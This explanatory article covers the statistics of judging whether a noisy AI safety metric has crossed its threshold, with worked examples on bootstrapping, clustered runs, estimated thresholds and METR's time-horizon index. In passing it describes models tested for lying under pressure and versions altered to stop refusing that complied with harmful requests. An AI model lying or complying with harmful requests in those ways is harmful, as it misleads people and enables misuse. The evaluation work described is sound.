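# Estimating the probability that a noisy AI safety metric has crossed its threshold

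## Safety metrics, thresholds and sampling noise

AI developers test their systems for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, and base many decisions on whether a measured score is above or below a limit. For example, a developer may release a model if its score on a test of hacking skill is below the limit, and otherwise add safeguards or withhold the model. The score is only an estimate, because different test questions or a second run of the same test would give a somewhat different result. A system that scores below the limit may therefore have a true value above it. Standard statistical methods can estimate how likely this is.

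### Safety metrics

A safety metric is any number that people use to judge how dangerous an AI system is. By convention, a higher value means more danger, though in some published metrics it means less.

The simplest safety metric is a score on a set of tasks. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, names several such tests in its *Risk Management Framework* (2025). One is Cybench, which scores a model by the share of 40 hacking challenges it solves.

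To compute a fitted index, an analyst fits a statistical model to many results, often from tasks of very different difficulty, and takes a single number from the fitted model. One example is the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

A failure rate is how often a system does something it should not. xAI measures the share of restricted biology and chemistry queries that its models answer, and how often they lie on MASK, a test that compares a model's reply to a neutral question with its reply under pressure to lie. Counting failures works like counting solved tasks, except when failures are so rare that a test finds none, a zero-failure result that requires different methods.

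### Thresholds

A threshold is the value of the metric at which the decision changes. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish between limits on computing power, capabilities and risk. The EU's AI Act uses a limit on computing power, classing general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations as posing systemic risk. Limits on risk are common in older industries. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates for AI are still too unreliable to use in this way. They recommend that companies use risk limits to help set capability limits, and rely mainly on the capability limits.

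Capability thresholds can take different forms. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) give the example of skill at finding software vulnerabilities, which an evaluator might express as a test score, the number of vulnerabilities found from a given list, or "high-school level performance". They also say that a threshold can be based on an unacceptable level of risk or on a baseline, such as the capability that attackers already have.

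A threshold has sampling error of its own if it was computed from data rather than chosen. The EU's figure of 10^25 was chosen, so it is known exactly, though it may be a poor choice. In a draft framework from February 2025, xAI (2025) chose a provisional limit of "e.g. 15%" for a test of practical virology and gave the average expert virologist's score as 22.1%. Had xAI set the limit at the experts' average, the threshold would have been an estimate, because another group of virologists would have scored a little higher or lower. A threshold can also come from an earlier trend, as with Anthropic's slope ratio, which a later section covers.

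Gekker and colleagues ask that a threshold be easy to resolve, meaning that experts who look at the results should agree on whether the system has crossed it. Careful wording helps somewhat, but not when the estimate is so close to the threshold that a rerun could put it on the other side.

### Where the noise comes from

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the noise in a test score into two parts. Prediction noise arises because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Data noise arises because the test could have used a different, equally good set of questions. The variances of the two parts add up to the total variance.

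Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, and they are the same 50 on every rerun. Its score never changes between reruns, but a fresh draw of 100 questions from the same source would typically move the count by about 5, the figure Wang derives. If a model instead has an even chance on every question, its reruns also scatter by about 5. Averaging ten runs reduces that scatter to about 1.6, but changes nothing for the first model.

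Some evaluators nonetheless report only the scatter between runs, and Wang objects to this practice. Reporting only that scatter is correct when the questions on the test are the only ones that matter, as in a driving test with a published question list. A safety test is rarely like that, since its 40 hacking challenges stand in for all the systems an attacker might target. Wang also found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise when two models answer the same questions. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so much of the difficulty cancels out of the difference between their scores. A comparison with a fixed threshold involves only one model, so none of the data noise cancels.

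Graders also add noise. Another language model often grades open-ended answers, and its verdicts depend on which model the evaluator picked and how the grading instructions were phrased. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that the usual standard errors, which ignore these choices, were 53 to 70% smaller than corrected ones in applications to safety and ideology. Adding items makes the understatement worse, because it shrinks the usual standard error but not the error from relying on a single choice of grader.

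When a metric is an index read off a fitted curve, the fit adds uncertainty. Leaving out a few tasks shifts the curve and the index, and so would choosing a different type of curve.

### From a standard error to a probability

The standard error is the typical size of the difference between an estimate and the true value that is due to sampling. For a share p of N tasks, each tried once and independent of the others, it is

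SE = √( p(1 − p) / N ).

Wang's example is HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. If a model solves half of them, its score has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions.

A hypothetical system has a safety metric of 0.42, with a standard error of 0.05, and the threshold is 0.50. About 97 pass-or-fail tasks, tried once each, would give a standard error of this size. The margin, which is the threshold minus the metric, is 0.08. Comparing only the metric and the threshold gives the result "below", whether the standard error is 0.001, 0.05 or 0.3.

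A confidence interval expresses sampling noise as a range, computed so that it contains the true value in a stated share of repetitions of the whole test, usually 95%. When errors follow the normal distribution, the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, here from 0.32 to 0.52. A safety decision only needs to guard against the true value being too high, so an upper confidence bound is often more useful. This is a value computed so that it lies above the true one in 95% of repetitions. Here it is 1.645 standard errors above the estimate, at 0.502. The invented system therefore passes if only its estimate is compared with the threshold, but narrowly fails if the upper bound must be below 0.50.

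The margin of 0.08 is 1.6 standard errors. A normally distributed quantity falls below its mean plus 1.6 standard deviations about 94.5% of the time, so under the normal approximation, the probability that the system is below the threshold is about 94.5%. This may not be the probability that the system is safe. Later sections examine what the figure means and how useful it is.

The 94.5% is only as reliable as the standard error behind it. If the 0.05 left out grader noise to the degree that Messing found, the corrected standard error would be between about 0.11 and 0.17, and the 94.5% would drop to between 77% and 68%. Messing's percentages come from his own applications and may not apply to another test, but an error of this kind can clearly matter more than anything in the later arithmetic.

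### The bare comparison in teaching and in practice

Some guidance on AI safety still compares a metric with its threshold without an error bar. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers templates for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for its purpose. Its example of statistical reasoning is a process-analysis system with an estimated risk score of 0.18, in an organisation whose limit is 0.25. The system counts as acceptable for deployment because its score is below the limit.

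Whether that conclusion is sound depends on the sample size, which the example doesn't give. If 0.18 were a failure rate from 50 independent cases, its standard error would be 0.054, and the normal approximation would give about a 90% probability that the true rate is below 0.25. With 500 cases, the standard error would be 0.017, and sampling error would leave hardly any doubt. Elsewhere in the paper, Lee and colleagues ask analysts to report confidence intervals and carry uncertainty through to the result. Their case study, on AI-assisted review of government tenders, applies bootstrapped tests to 200 synthetic cases. But a reader who copies the short example will learn to compare a metric with its threshold without accounting for sampling error.

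The companies that build the most capable models use thresholds in published safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes the "if-then" logic these frameworks should follow: if a risk indicator reaches its threshold, the safeguards must reach a matching level, and if they cannot, the company should pause. The paper scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate, often because its limits used words such as "severe" with no measurable condition.

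OpenAI defines its Critical threshold for hacking ability in words. A model meets it if, once equipped with suitable tools and access, it can discover new security flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, with no human directing the individual steps. OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that its model Astra meets this description. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework, so the rules may soon change. Evaluators can be unsure whether a model fits such a description, but without a numerical threshold they have no margin to divide by a standard error.

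xAI was an exception for a while. In August 2025 it made deployment conditional on an answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted queries and a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, and it kept both limits in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) that December. The limits drew criticism. The complaint in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, was that meeting them is little evidence of safety, and that xAI had not reported whether it met the limit on restricted queries.

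The rule for restricted queries is also open to a statistical objection, because it specifies neither a number of queries nor a confidence level. Suppose the test had 100 independent queries and the true answer rate were 6%, above the limit. The model would answer four or fewer, and so pass, in about 28% of tests. Declaring a system below the threshold when it is above is a false clearance. The opposite error, a false alarm, is declining to declare a system below the threshold when it is below. Gekker and colleagues warn about both errors, because a missed danger can do serious harm, while needless restrictions deprive people of the model's benefits and, in time, reduce their trust in the test.

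Neither number appears in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June 2026. The company now applies acceptance criteria with "a margin of security", but does not give the margin's size. Its final decision is an overall judgment that also considers how reliable the evaluations were. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) supports such a margin, advising that thresholds leave room for uncertain estimates. But it also quotes the commitments that sixteen companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, under which "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". A limit with a number, a sample size and a confidence level would make breaches much easier to assess.

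### The bootstrap by hand

The standard error formula works for a simple proportion. Many other metrics have no formula, or only one that rests on doubtful assumptions, so analysts use the bootstrap. They draw new datasets from the observed one, recompute the estimate on each, and measure how much it varies.

Five scores are enough to show the steps. Say a system scored 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 on five tasks, with a mean of 0.40. Write each score on a slip of paper and put the slips in a hat. Draw one, note the score, put the slip back, and repeat until there are five scores on the list. Because every slip goes back, some scores turn up twice or more and others not at all. The new list together with its mean is one replicate. Three replicates might look like this:

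| Replicate | Scores drawn | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.7, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.60 |

In practice, a computer draws thousands of these replicates. The standard deviation of their means is the bootstrap estimate of the standard error. Analysts often report the fraction of means below the threshold as the probability of being safe. With a threshold of 0.50, two of the three replicates here are below it.

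Five scores give only 5^5 = 3,125 equally likely sequences of draws, few enough to enumerate. Their means have a standard deviation of 0.102, and 2,513 of them (80.4%) are below 0.50. The normal approximation gives about 84%. Most of the gap comes from the 155 sequences whose mean is exactly 0.50, which do not count as below.

The procedure uses the observed scores to represent all the tasks that the evaluator might have chosen. Five scores do this poorly, because no replicate can contain a task harder than the hardest or easier than the easiest one observed. The spread also comes out somewhat narrow (the usual small-sample correction would raise the standard error from 0.102 to 0.114). If the tasks come in families of similar tasks, the resampling unit should be a whole family rather than a single score. The analyst can also replace the mean with any other calculation, including fitting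 an index.

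## Resampling the metric

Resampling a fitted index takes the same steps as resampling a mean, with a longer calculation inside each replicate. The analyst:

1. chooses the resampling unit, such as a prompt or a task family;
2. draws as many units as the evaluation had, with replacement, keeping all the results that belong to each one;
3. repeats the whole calculation on the new dataset, including any weighting, curve fitting and selection;
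4. stores the estimate, and returns to step 2 until there are enough replicates.

As before, the stored estimates give the standard error and the share below the threshold. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these estimates are the ends of a 95% confidence interval.

For a plain success rate, the normal approximation works about as well as the bootstrap. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. The job-search company Indeed quotes this advice in a simulation study on its engineering blog but recommends the bootstrap anyway, because such complications are common. In its simulation of 200 inputs run five times each, 95% intervals for accuracy contained the true value in 95.2% of trials with the bootstrap and 94.7% with the normal approximation. An index read off a fitted curve is a complicated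 estimator, so the bootstrap is useful here even by Miller's standard.

### Choosing the resampling unit

The resampling unit should be whatever would differ if someone ran the evaluation again from scratch. If a new evaluation would use new prompts, the unit is a prompt together with all its runs. If it would use new families of tasks, the unit is the family. If only the answers could change, the analyst should keep every prompt and resample the runs within it.

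The right unit to resample depends on the question. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved its tests to new software and compared five models' results on the same tasks under the old and new software. All the new time horizons fell inside the old 95% intervals. But those intervals allow for new task families and tasks as well as new runs, so they are too wide for a comparison in which the tasks stay the same. When METR compared scores task by task, two of the models, GPT-4o and o3, had done significantly better on the old software.

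An analyst can also resample the AI models. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, fits a trend line to METR's time horizons and resamples the models 10,000 times. The bands show how far the trend would move with a different selection of models. As the paper notes, they leave out the uncertainty in METR's sample of tasks. A narrow band would therefore not be evidence that any single model's time horizon is precise.

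### Repeated runs and clustered data

Suppose an evaluator runs 100 prompts 10 times each, and two runs of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. The 1,000 results carry much less information than 1,000 independent trials. If a single result has variance σ², the average of m runs on one prompt has variance σ²(1 + (m − 1)r)/m, where r is the correlation between runs. Averaging over n prompts divides this by n. Setting the result equal to σ²/N_eff gives the number of independent trials that would be equally informative:

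N_eff = nm / (1 + (m − 1)r) = 1,000 / 5.5 ≈ 182.

If the invented system's score of 0.42 came from this test, an analyst who treated all 1,000 results as independent would get a standard error of 0.016, but the correct figure is 0.037. With the correct figure, the margin of 0.08 is 2.2 standard errors rather than 5.1. Under the normal approximation, the probability that the system is above the threshold is then about 1.4%, rather than less than one in a million.

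More runs of the same prompts would barely help, because N_eff approaches n/r, which is 200 here, as m grows. Running 1,000 prompts once each would give an N_eff of 1,000. How much repetition helps depends on r, which varies a lot. When Indeed measured how much step-by-step reasoning improved the answers of five small models, its estimates of r ranged from about 0 to 0.89.

A model's repeated attempts at the same METR task are strongly correlated. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that 83% of sets of attempts by one model at one task were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent and METR's fitted success rates were correct. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90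 minutes and 3 hours, always fails at about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each attempt at the mixed tasks, the correlation r would be about 0.67, and six attempts at one task would be equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

An analyst who resamples whole prompts, with all their runs, doesn't need to estimate r, because correlated runs stay together. Drawing the runs again within each drawn prompt makes the intervals too wide, because the average of the observed runs already contains the noise between runs and the second draw adds it again. In Indeed's simulation, with 200 inputs, five runs each and a correlation of only 0.025, the second draw made the intervals 31% wider than resampling whole inputs did, and they contained the true value 98.9% of the time instead of the intended 95%. With r = 0.5 and 10 runs per prompt, the same reasoning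 implies intervals only about 4% too wide.

Another shortcut, replacing the runs on each prompt with their most common answer, estimates the accuracy of a majority vote instead of a single run. If a model answers every two-choice question correctly 70% of the time, a majority vote of three runs would be correct 78% of the time. When Indeed used the most common of three answers, its 95% intervals contained the true single-run accuracy in only 6.7% of trials.

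### METR's time-horizon bootstrap

METR's time horizon is an index fitted to clustered data, so its bootstrap uses all of these steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and METR later enlarged the task suite to 228 tasks in 79 families, each containing 1 to 20 similar tasks.

METR first marks every attempt as a success or a failure. It then fits a logistic curve for each AI model, in which the probability of success depends on the logarithm of t, the time a human needs for the task:

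p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t))).

The fit has two unknowns. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 60 minutes and β at 1, the model would succeed at 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of 4-hour tasks.

Large families would dominate an unweighted fit, so METR gives each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks then has 4 times the weight of a single-task family, instead of 16 times. METR chooses h and β to maximise the weighted log-likelihood, which gives the curve that makes the observed results, as weighted, most probable.

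For each replicate, METR draws families with replacement, then tasks within each drawn family, then attempts within each drawn task. It recomputes the weights, refits h and β, and stores h. Kwa and colleagues used 10,000 replicates. Holding β at its original value would leave out the variation that arises because a steeper or flatter curve crosses 50% at a different task length.

METR resamples task families, tasks and attempts, which counts some noise twice. This matters little for attempts, because attempts at the same task are strongly correlated, but it could matter more for tasks. If every family had three unrelated tasks, resampling tasks as well as families would make the standard error of an average about 29% too large. The real excess is probably smaller, because tasks in a family are usually alike and many families are small, but METR's intervals may still be somewhat wider than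 necessary.

The intervals are wide in any case. The first five rows below are METR's figures from January 2026, before a correction in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

| Model | Time horizon | 95% interval | Upper end ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min | 2.0 |
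| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 min | 32 to 106 min | 1.8 |
| o3 | 121 min | 74 to 201 min | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 214 min | 117 to 480 min | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 min | 170 to 729 min | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 5.5 |

Intervals widen for the strongest models because the suite has few tasks long enough to challenge them. In METR's earlier suite, which had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. With 31 such tasks, it fell to 2.3 times. In a March 2026 note on its modelling choices, METR described task selection as probably the largest source of uncertainty in the results.

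Suppose a safety rule set a threshold of eight hours, or 480 minutes. Opus 4.5's estimate is 320 minutes, which on a logarithmic scale is log(480/320), or 0.41, below the threshold. The interval corresponds to a standard error of about 0.37 on that scale, so the estimate is only 1.1 standard errors below the threshold. The normal approximation then gives about an 86% probability that the horizon is below eight hours. An analyst with METR's replicates could skip the approximation and count how many are under 480 minutes.

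### Choosing and measuring on the same data

Some indices involve a choice as well as a fit. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) presents a tool that checks whether someone has removed a language model's safety training. The user gives the model 16 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, such as a request to build an explosive device and a request to build a birdhouse, and records its activations, the numbers the network computes internally. The tool draws a line through the average harmful activation and the average harmless one, and measures how far apart the two groups are along it, in standard deviations. A higher score means safer, and a score above 3.5 is a pass.

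Messenger tested 14 models on three concepts each, giving 42 scores, and resampled the 16 pairs 1,000 times. The 95% intervals had a median width of 3.36, almost as large as the pass mark, and 26 of the 42 intervals included the pass mark. For most of these scores, 16 pairs were too few to show whether the true value was above or below it.

The scores are also biased upward. The tool uses the same 16 pairs to find the direction that separates the groups, to choose the network layer with the largest separation, and then to measure that separation. Some of the apparent difference between the groups is due to chance, and the direction is fitted partly to that chance difference.

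A simple case shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the two groups don't differ, and activations vary independently in 100 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The difference between two averages of 16 then has a variance of 2/16 in each dimension. The squared distance between the averages is about 12.5 over all 100 dimensions, so the distance is about 3.5. Each group still has a standard deviation of about 1 along the line between the averages, so a model with no separation would score about 3.5, level with the pass mark. It would score about 0 if fresh pairs were measured along the same line. Real activations vary much more in some dimensions than in others, which can make the bias far smaller. Two models with no safety training scored only 0.69 and 0.48.

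Repeating the choice in each replicate captures how much the choice varies but doesn't remove the bias, because each replicate again chooses and measures on the same pairs. A better remedy is to choose the direction and layer on some pairs and measure the separation on others. Messenger suggests an improvement of this kind for future versions and, for now, recommends reporting the lower end of the interval, which is the cautious end when higher means safer. On the concept of harmful content, eight models passed on their estimates, but six of them would fall below 3.5 using the lower end. Four are ordinary models trained to follow instructions. The other two are versions altered to stop refusing, and they complied with nearly every harmful request in a separate test, so failing them would be the right result.

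Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 8.37, above its own interval of 3.64 to 7.95. Messenger attributes this to the choice of direction, but that would not normally put the estimate above the whole interval. If a new direction was chosen for each replicate, the replicates should be inflated too, and if the original direction was reused, they should scatter around 8.37. Messenger resampled stored measurements instead of running the models again, and may have calculated the replicates slightly differently from the estimate. When an estimate falls outside its own interval, the analyst should check the code before reporting the share of replicates below the threshold.

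### Subsampling without replacement

Another way to make replicates is to draw without replacement, for example by recomputing the index on a random 80% of the tasks each time. These replicates vary too little, because any two of them share most of their tasks.

The shortfall is easy to calculate for the mean of n independent units with variance s². The standard error squared is s²/n. A random subsample containing a fraction f of the units has a mean that varies around the full mean with variance

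(s² / fn) × (1 − f) = (s² / n) × (1 − f)/f.

The factor 1 − f appears because the subsamples are drawn without replacement. At f = 1, every subsample is the whole dataset, so the estimates don't vary. Taking square roots gives the standard deviation of the subsample estimates, which is the true standard error times √((1 − f)/f). For 80% subsamples, this multiplier is √(0.2/0.8), or one half. To estimate the true standard error, the analyst multiplies the observed standard deviation by √(f/(1 − f)), which is 1 at 50% (no correction), 2 at 80% and 3 at 90%.

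In the invented example, the standard error is 0.05, but the 80% subsamples would have a standard deviation of half that, 0.025. The margin of 0.08 would then look like 3.2 standard errors, and about 99.9% of subsamples would fall below the threshold, compared with 94.5% under the correct standard error. The analyst can correct this share by doubling each subsample's distance from the full estimate before counting. The next section discusses this problem as it applies to Anthropic's subsampling of benchmarks.

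The correction also works approximately for smooth statistics, which change only slightly when the weight of one unit changes slightly. Most fitted indices are smooth unless the fit is unstable. A maximum is not smooth, and if one task has the highest score, the 80% of subsamples that contain it all have the same maximum. The units must also be independent, so with clustered data the analyst should leave out whole prompts or families rather than single runs.

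### How many replicates

The share of replicates below the threshold has its own simulation error, because another set of random draws would give a slightly different share. For a share p from B replicates, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/B). At p = 0.95, this is about 0.022 for 100 replicates, 0.007 for 1,000 and 0.002 for 10,000.

With 100 replicates, a share of 95% could easily have come out at 91% or 99%. If a rule requires at least 95%, whether the system passes could depend on the random seed. The invented system, at 94.5%, would fail with unlimited replicates but pass in roughly half of bootstraps with 100. When each fit takes seconds, there is little reason to stop at 100 replicates. A thousand are enough for a rough figure, and 10,000 are better when the share is close to a required value.

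Extra replicates reduce only this simulation error. They can't narrow the interval that 16 prompt pairs give, because they add no new prompts.

### Signs of a bad bootstrap

A histogram of the replicates will often reveal problems that don't show in the share alone.

Some fits may fail. If a replicate contains only successes, METR's logistic curve has no finite best horizon, since a longer one always fits better. For a capability metric, failures of this kind occur in the replicates where the system did best, so dropping them makes the system look less dangerous. If 40 of 1,000 fits fail and 912 of the other 960 are below the threshold, the share below the threshold is 95.0% when the analyst drops the failures and 91.2% when the analyst counts them as above it. The analyst should report both figures and the number of failed fits.

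Many replicates may also fall exactly at a limit. If software caps a time horizon at the length of the longest task, for example, replicates at the cap make the standard deviation too small. Without a cap, the estimates can extend beyond the range of the data. None of METR's tasks takes a human more than 30 hours, yet the interval for Opus 4.6 extends to 66 hours, so its upper end depends on the shape of the curve in a range where there are no tasks to check it. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and a share computed for a threshold in that range would be unreliable too. When a test finds no failures, every replicate is at the limit, with a failure rate of zero, so the bootstrap standard error is also zero, however short the test was.

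A few units may largely determine the estimate. With more than a handful of units, each one is missing from about 37% of replicates, so if the index depends mostly on a single family, the histogram may have two peaks, one from the replicates that include that family and one from those that don't. The analyst can check for this by leaving out one unit at a time and recomputing the index.

METR found something similar when it left out the tasks whose contents are public. For most models the time horizon changed by 5 to 10%, but for Opus 4.6 it fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR traced the difference almost entirely to RE-Bench, five eight-hour machine-learning research tasks on which the model did unusually well. The scores seemed legitimate, so the drop isn't a reason to discard them. But under a hypothetical eight-hour threshold, leaving out those tasks would move the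 estimate from above the threshold to below it.

Weak results in one range of task lengths can instead lower the index. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly 60% of METR's one-to-two-hour tasks, yet had an estimated time horizon of 59 minutes. It solved none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and those failures lowered the whole curve.

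## When the threshold is also an estimate

A threshold computed from data has its own standard error, and treating it as exact usually makes the comparison look more certain than it is.

### Where estimated thresholds come from

Some thresholds are estimates because they come from human baselines. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic counts a score on a virology test as notable if it reaches the experts' average of 0.221, a figure xAI also cited. The model scored 0.58, so no plausible error in the experts' average would change the result.

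The card's test of RNA design depends more on which people were used for comparison. A model studies RNA sequences with measured scores, predicts the scores of other sequences, and designs new ones. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics has given this task to 57 people who work on machine learning in biology. Anthropic compares a model's average with the group's 75th percentile and with its best performer. A different 57 people would have given different thresholds. Counting from the bottom, a 95% interval for the 75th percentile runs from roughly the 36th-ranked person to the 49th, or from the 64th to the 86th percentile of the group.

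The best score is a less stable threshold, because it tends to rise with the number of people tested. If Dyno tested another 57 people from the same population, there would be an even chance that one of them would beat the current best. A bootstrap wouldn't show this, because it only redraws the observed scores.

Other thresholds come from an earlier model or trend, as with Anthropic's slope ratio. Developers also fit thresholds to labelled examples, as when they choose the score above which a detector's result counts as a failure. The section on rare failures covers the same issue for failure rates compared with a reference rate.

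Whether the error in a threshold matters depends on the rule. If the rule sets the threshold at 0.221, the threshold is exact, wherever the number came from. If the rule is about whether a model outperforms the typical expert, the calculation should include the error in the experts' average.

### The variance of the margin

When both the threshold T and the metric M have sampling error, the variance of the margin is

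Var(T − M) = s_T² + s_M² − 2ρ s_T s_M,

where s_T and s_M are the two standard errors and ρ is the correlation between the errors. The product ρ s_T s_M is their covariance.

Suppose the threshold of 0.50 in the invented example is the average of a human baseline, with a standard error of 0.06. The metric is still 0.42, with a standard error of 0.05. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the margin is √(0.0025 + 0.0036), or 0.078. The margin of 0.08 is then only about one standard error, and the probability that the system is below the threshold drops from 94.5% to about 85%.

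| Threshold | Standard error of the margin | Margin in standard errors | Probability of being below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.050 | 1.60 | 94.5% |
| Estimated, errors independent | 0.078 | 1.02 | 85% |
| Estimated, correlation 0.6 | 0.050 | 1.60 | 94.5% |
| Estimated, correlation 0.7 | 0.044 | 1.84 | 97% |
| Estimated, correlation −0.7 | 0.101 | 0.79 | 78% |

If the humans and the system took the same test, their scores would share much of the error from its questions, and the shared error would cancel in the margin, as it does when comparing two models. If the correlation ρ between the two errors were 0.7, the probability would be about 97%, higher than with an exact threshold. An estimated threshold gives a more precise margin than an exact one whenever ρ is greater than s_T/(2s_M), which is 0.6 here.

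Errors can also be negatively correlated. An analyst might fit one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, with the model at the breakpoint included in both fits. Overestimating that model's score then makes the earlier line steeper and the later line flatter, so the errors add up when one slope is subtracted from the other.

### Resampling separately or jointly

Analysts rarely know ρ, but they can preserve the correlation by joint resampling, which recomputes the metric and the threshold within the same replicate. The five task scores from the first section show how much this can matter. Say that the threshold is now the human average on the same five tasks:

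| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.40 |
| Humans | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.50 |

In separate resampling, the analyst draws five system scores and five human scores independently. Each mean has a standard error of 0.102, so the margin of 0.10 has a standard error of 0.144. The normal approximation gives about a 76% probability that the system is below the threshold.

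To resample jointly, the analyst draws five tasks with replacement and takes both scores for each. The standard error of the margin is now 0.040, because much of the variation in task difficulty cancels. The margin is positive unless all five draws are task 2 or task 5, where the scores are equal. This happens in 32 of the 3,125 possible sequences, so the metric is below the threshold in the other 99.0%.

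Joint resampling is correct whenever something random affects both the metric and the threshold. The most obvious case is shared tasks, but shared graders also count, since a lenient grader raises both scores. With a panel of graders, the analyst should draw the graders once per replicate and use the same draw for both. With a single grader, resampling can't reveal the leniency, though much of it will cancel out if the grader is equally lenient with humans and machines.

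The score and the threshold also need to be resampled jointly when they come from the same fit. Anthropic refits its whole capability index each time it adds models, so old scores shift slightly from one system card to the next. Comparing a score from a July fit with a threshold from an April fit would add avoidable error.

If the metric and the threshold share no data, the analyst should resample them separately and subtract one set of replicates from the other. When a published threshold comes with only an estimate and a standard error, the analyst can draw its replicates from a normal distribution. Many human baselines need both joint and separate resampling. The analyst draws the questions once for the humans and the model together, but draws the people and the model's runs separately, because one person's performance doesn't affect the model's.

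### Ratios and Fieller's interval

Some thresholds are multiples of an estimate, such as "twice the earlier rate of progress". The natural statistic is then a ratio, which is unstable when the denominator is noisy. Suppose a capability index rose by 15 points a year in an earlier period, with a standard error of 3, and by 24 points a year in a later one, with a standard error of 6. The ratio is 1.6. If the true earlier rate were 9, two standard errors lower, the ratio would be 2.7. If it were 21, two standard errors higher, the ratio would be 1.1. Lowering the denominator changes the ratio more than raising it by the same amount, and the ratio grows without limit as the denominator approaches zero.

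Fieller's interval, named after the statistician Edgar Fieller, handles this without dividing. Let a be the numerator, b the denominator, and s_ab the covariance of their errors. If r is the true ratio, then a − rb should be close to zero. The 95% interval contains every value of r for which

(a − rb)² ≤ 1.96² (s_a² + r² s_b² − 2r s_ab).

With independent errors, the interval in the example runs from about 0.8 to 3.0, so it extends further above the estimate of 1.6 than below it. The interval has two finite ends only if the denominator, the earlier slope, is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If that slope had a standard error of 8 instead of 3, the interval would include every ratio above 0.6.

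If the earlier slope b is positive, the later slope a is more than twice as large exactly when the margin 2b − a is negative, so the decision doesn't require the ratio. Here the margin is 30 − 24 = 6 points a year. Doubling the earlier slope also doubles its standard error, so the margin's standard error is √((2 × 3)² + 6²), or 8.5. This gives about a 76% probability that the later slope is below the threshold.

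Differences are also safer than ratios in a bootstrap. Suppose one replicate has an earlier slope of −1 and a later slope of 20. Progress went from a slight decline to a rapid rise, but the ratio is −20, so a careless count would record the replicate as below the threshold of 2. Using the difference correctly places it above the threshold.

Taking logarithms also turns a ratio into a difference, and in this example it gives about the same probability. This works for quantities that are always positive, such as METR's time horizons, but not for slopes that may be zero or negative in some replicates.

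### Where a model's success curve crosses the human one

A small denominator can produce absurd estimates. METR found that human experts, like models, succeed less often on its longer tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, proposes measuring a model by the task length at which its success curve crosses the human one. Up to that length, the model is more reliable than METR's human experts.

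Both curves are straight lines when the log-odds of success are plotted against the logarithm of task length. The logarithm of the crossing point is the difference between the intercepts divided by the difference between the slopes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a slope of −0.58, compared with −0.38 for the humans, and the crossing is at 440 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 has a slope of −0.40, almost the same as the humans', and its crossing is at 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years.

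The author warns against taking that figure literally, because it is extremely sensitive to errors when the slopes are close. Doubling the gap between the slopes while keeping the intercepts the same would halve the logarithm and move the crossing to about 670,000 minutes, or 15 months. If the gap were zero, the lines would never cross.

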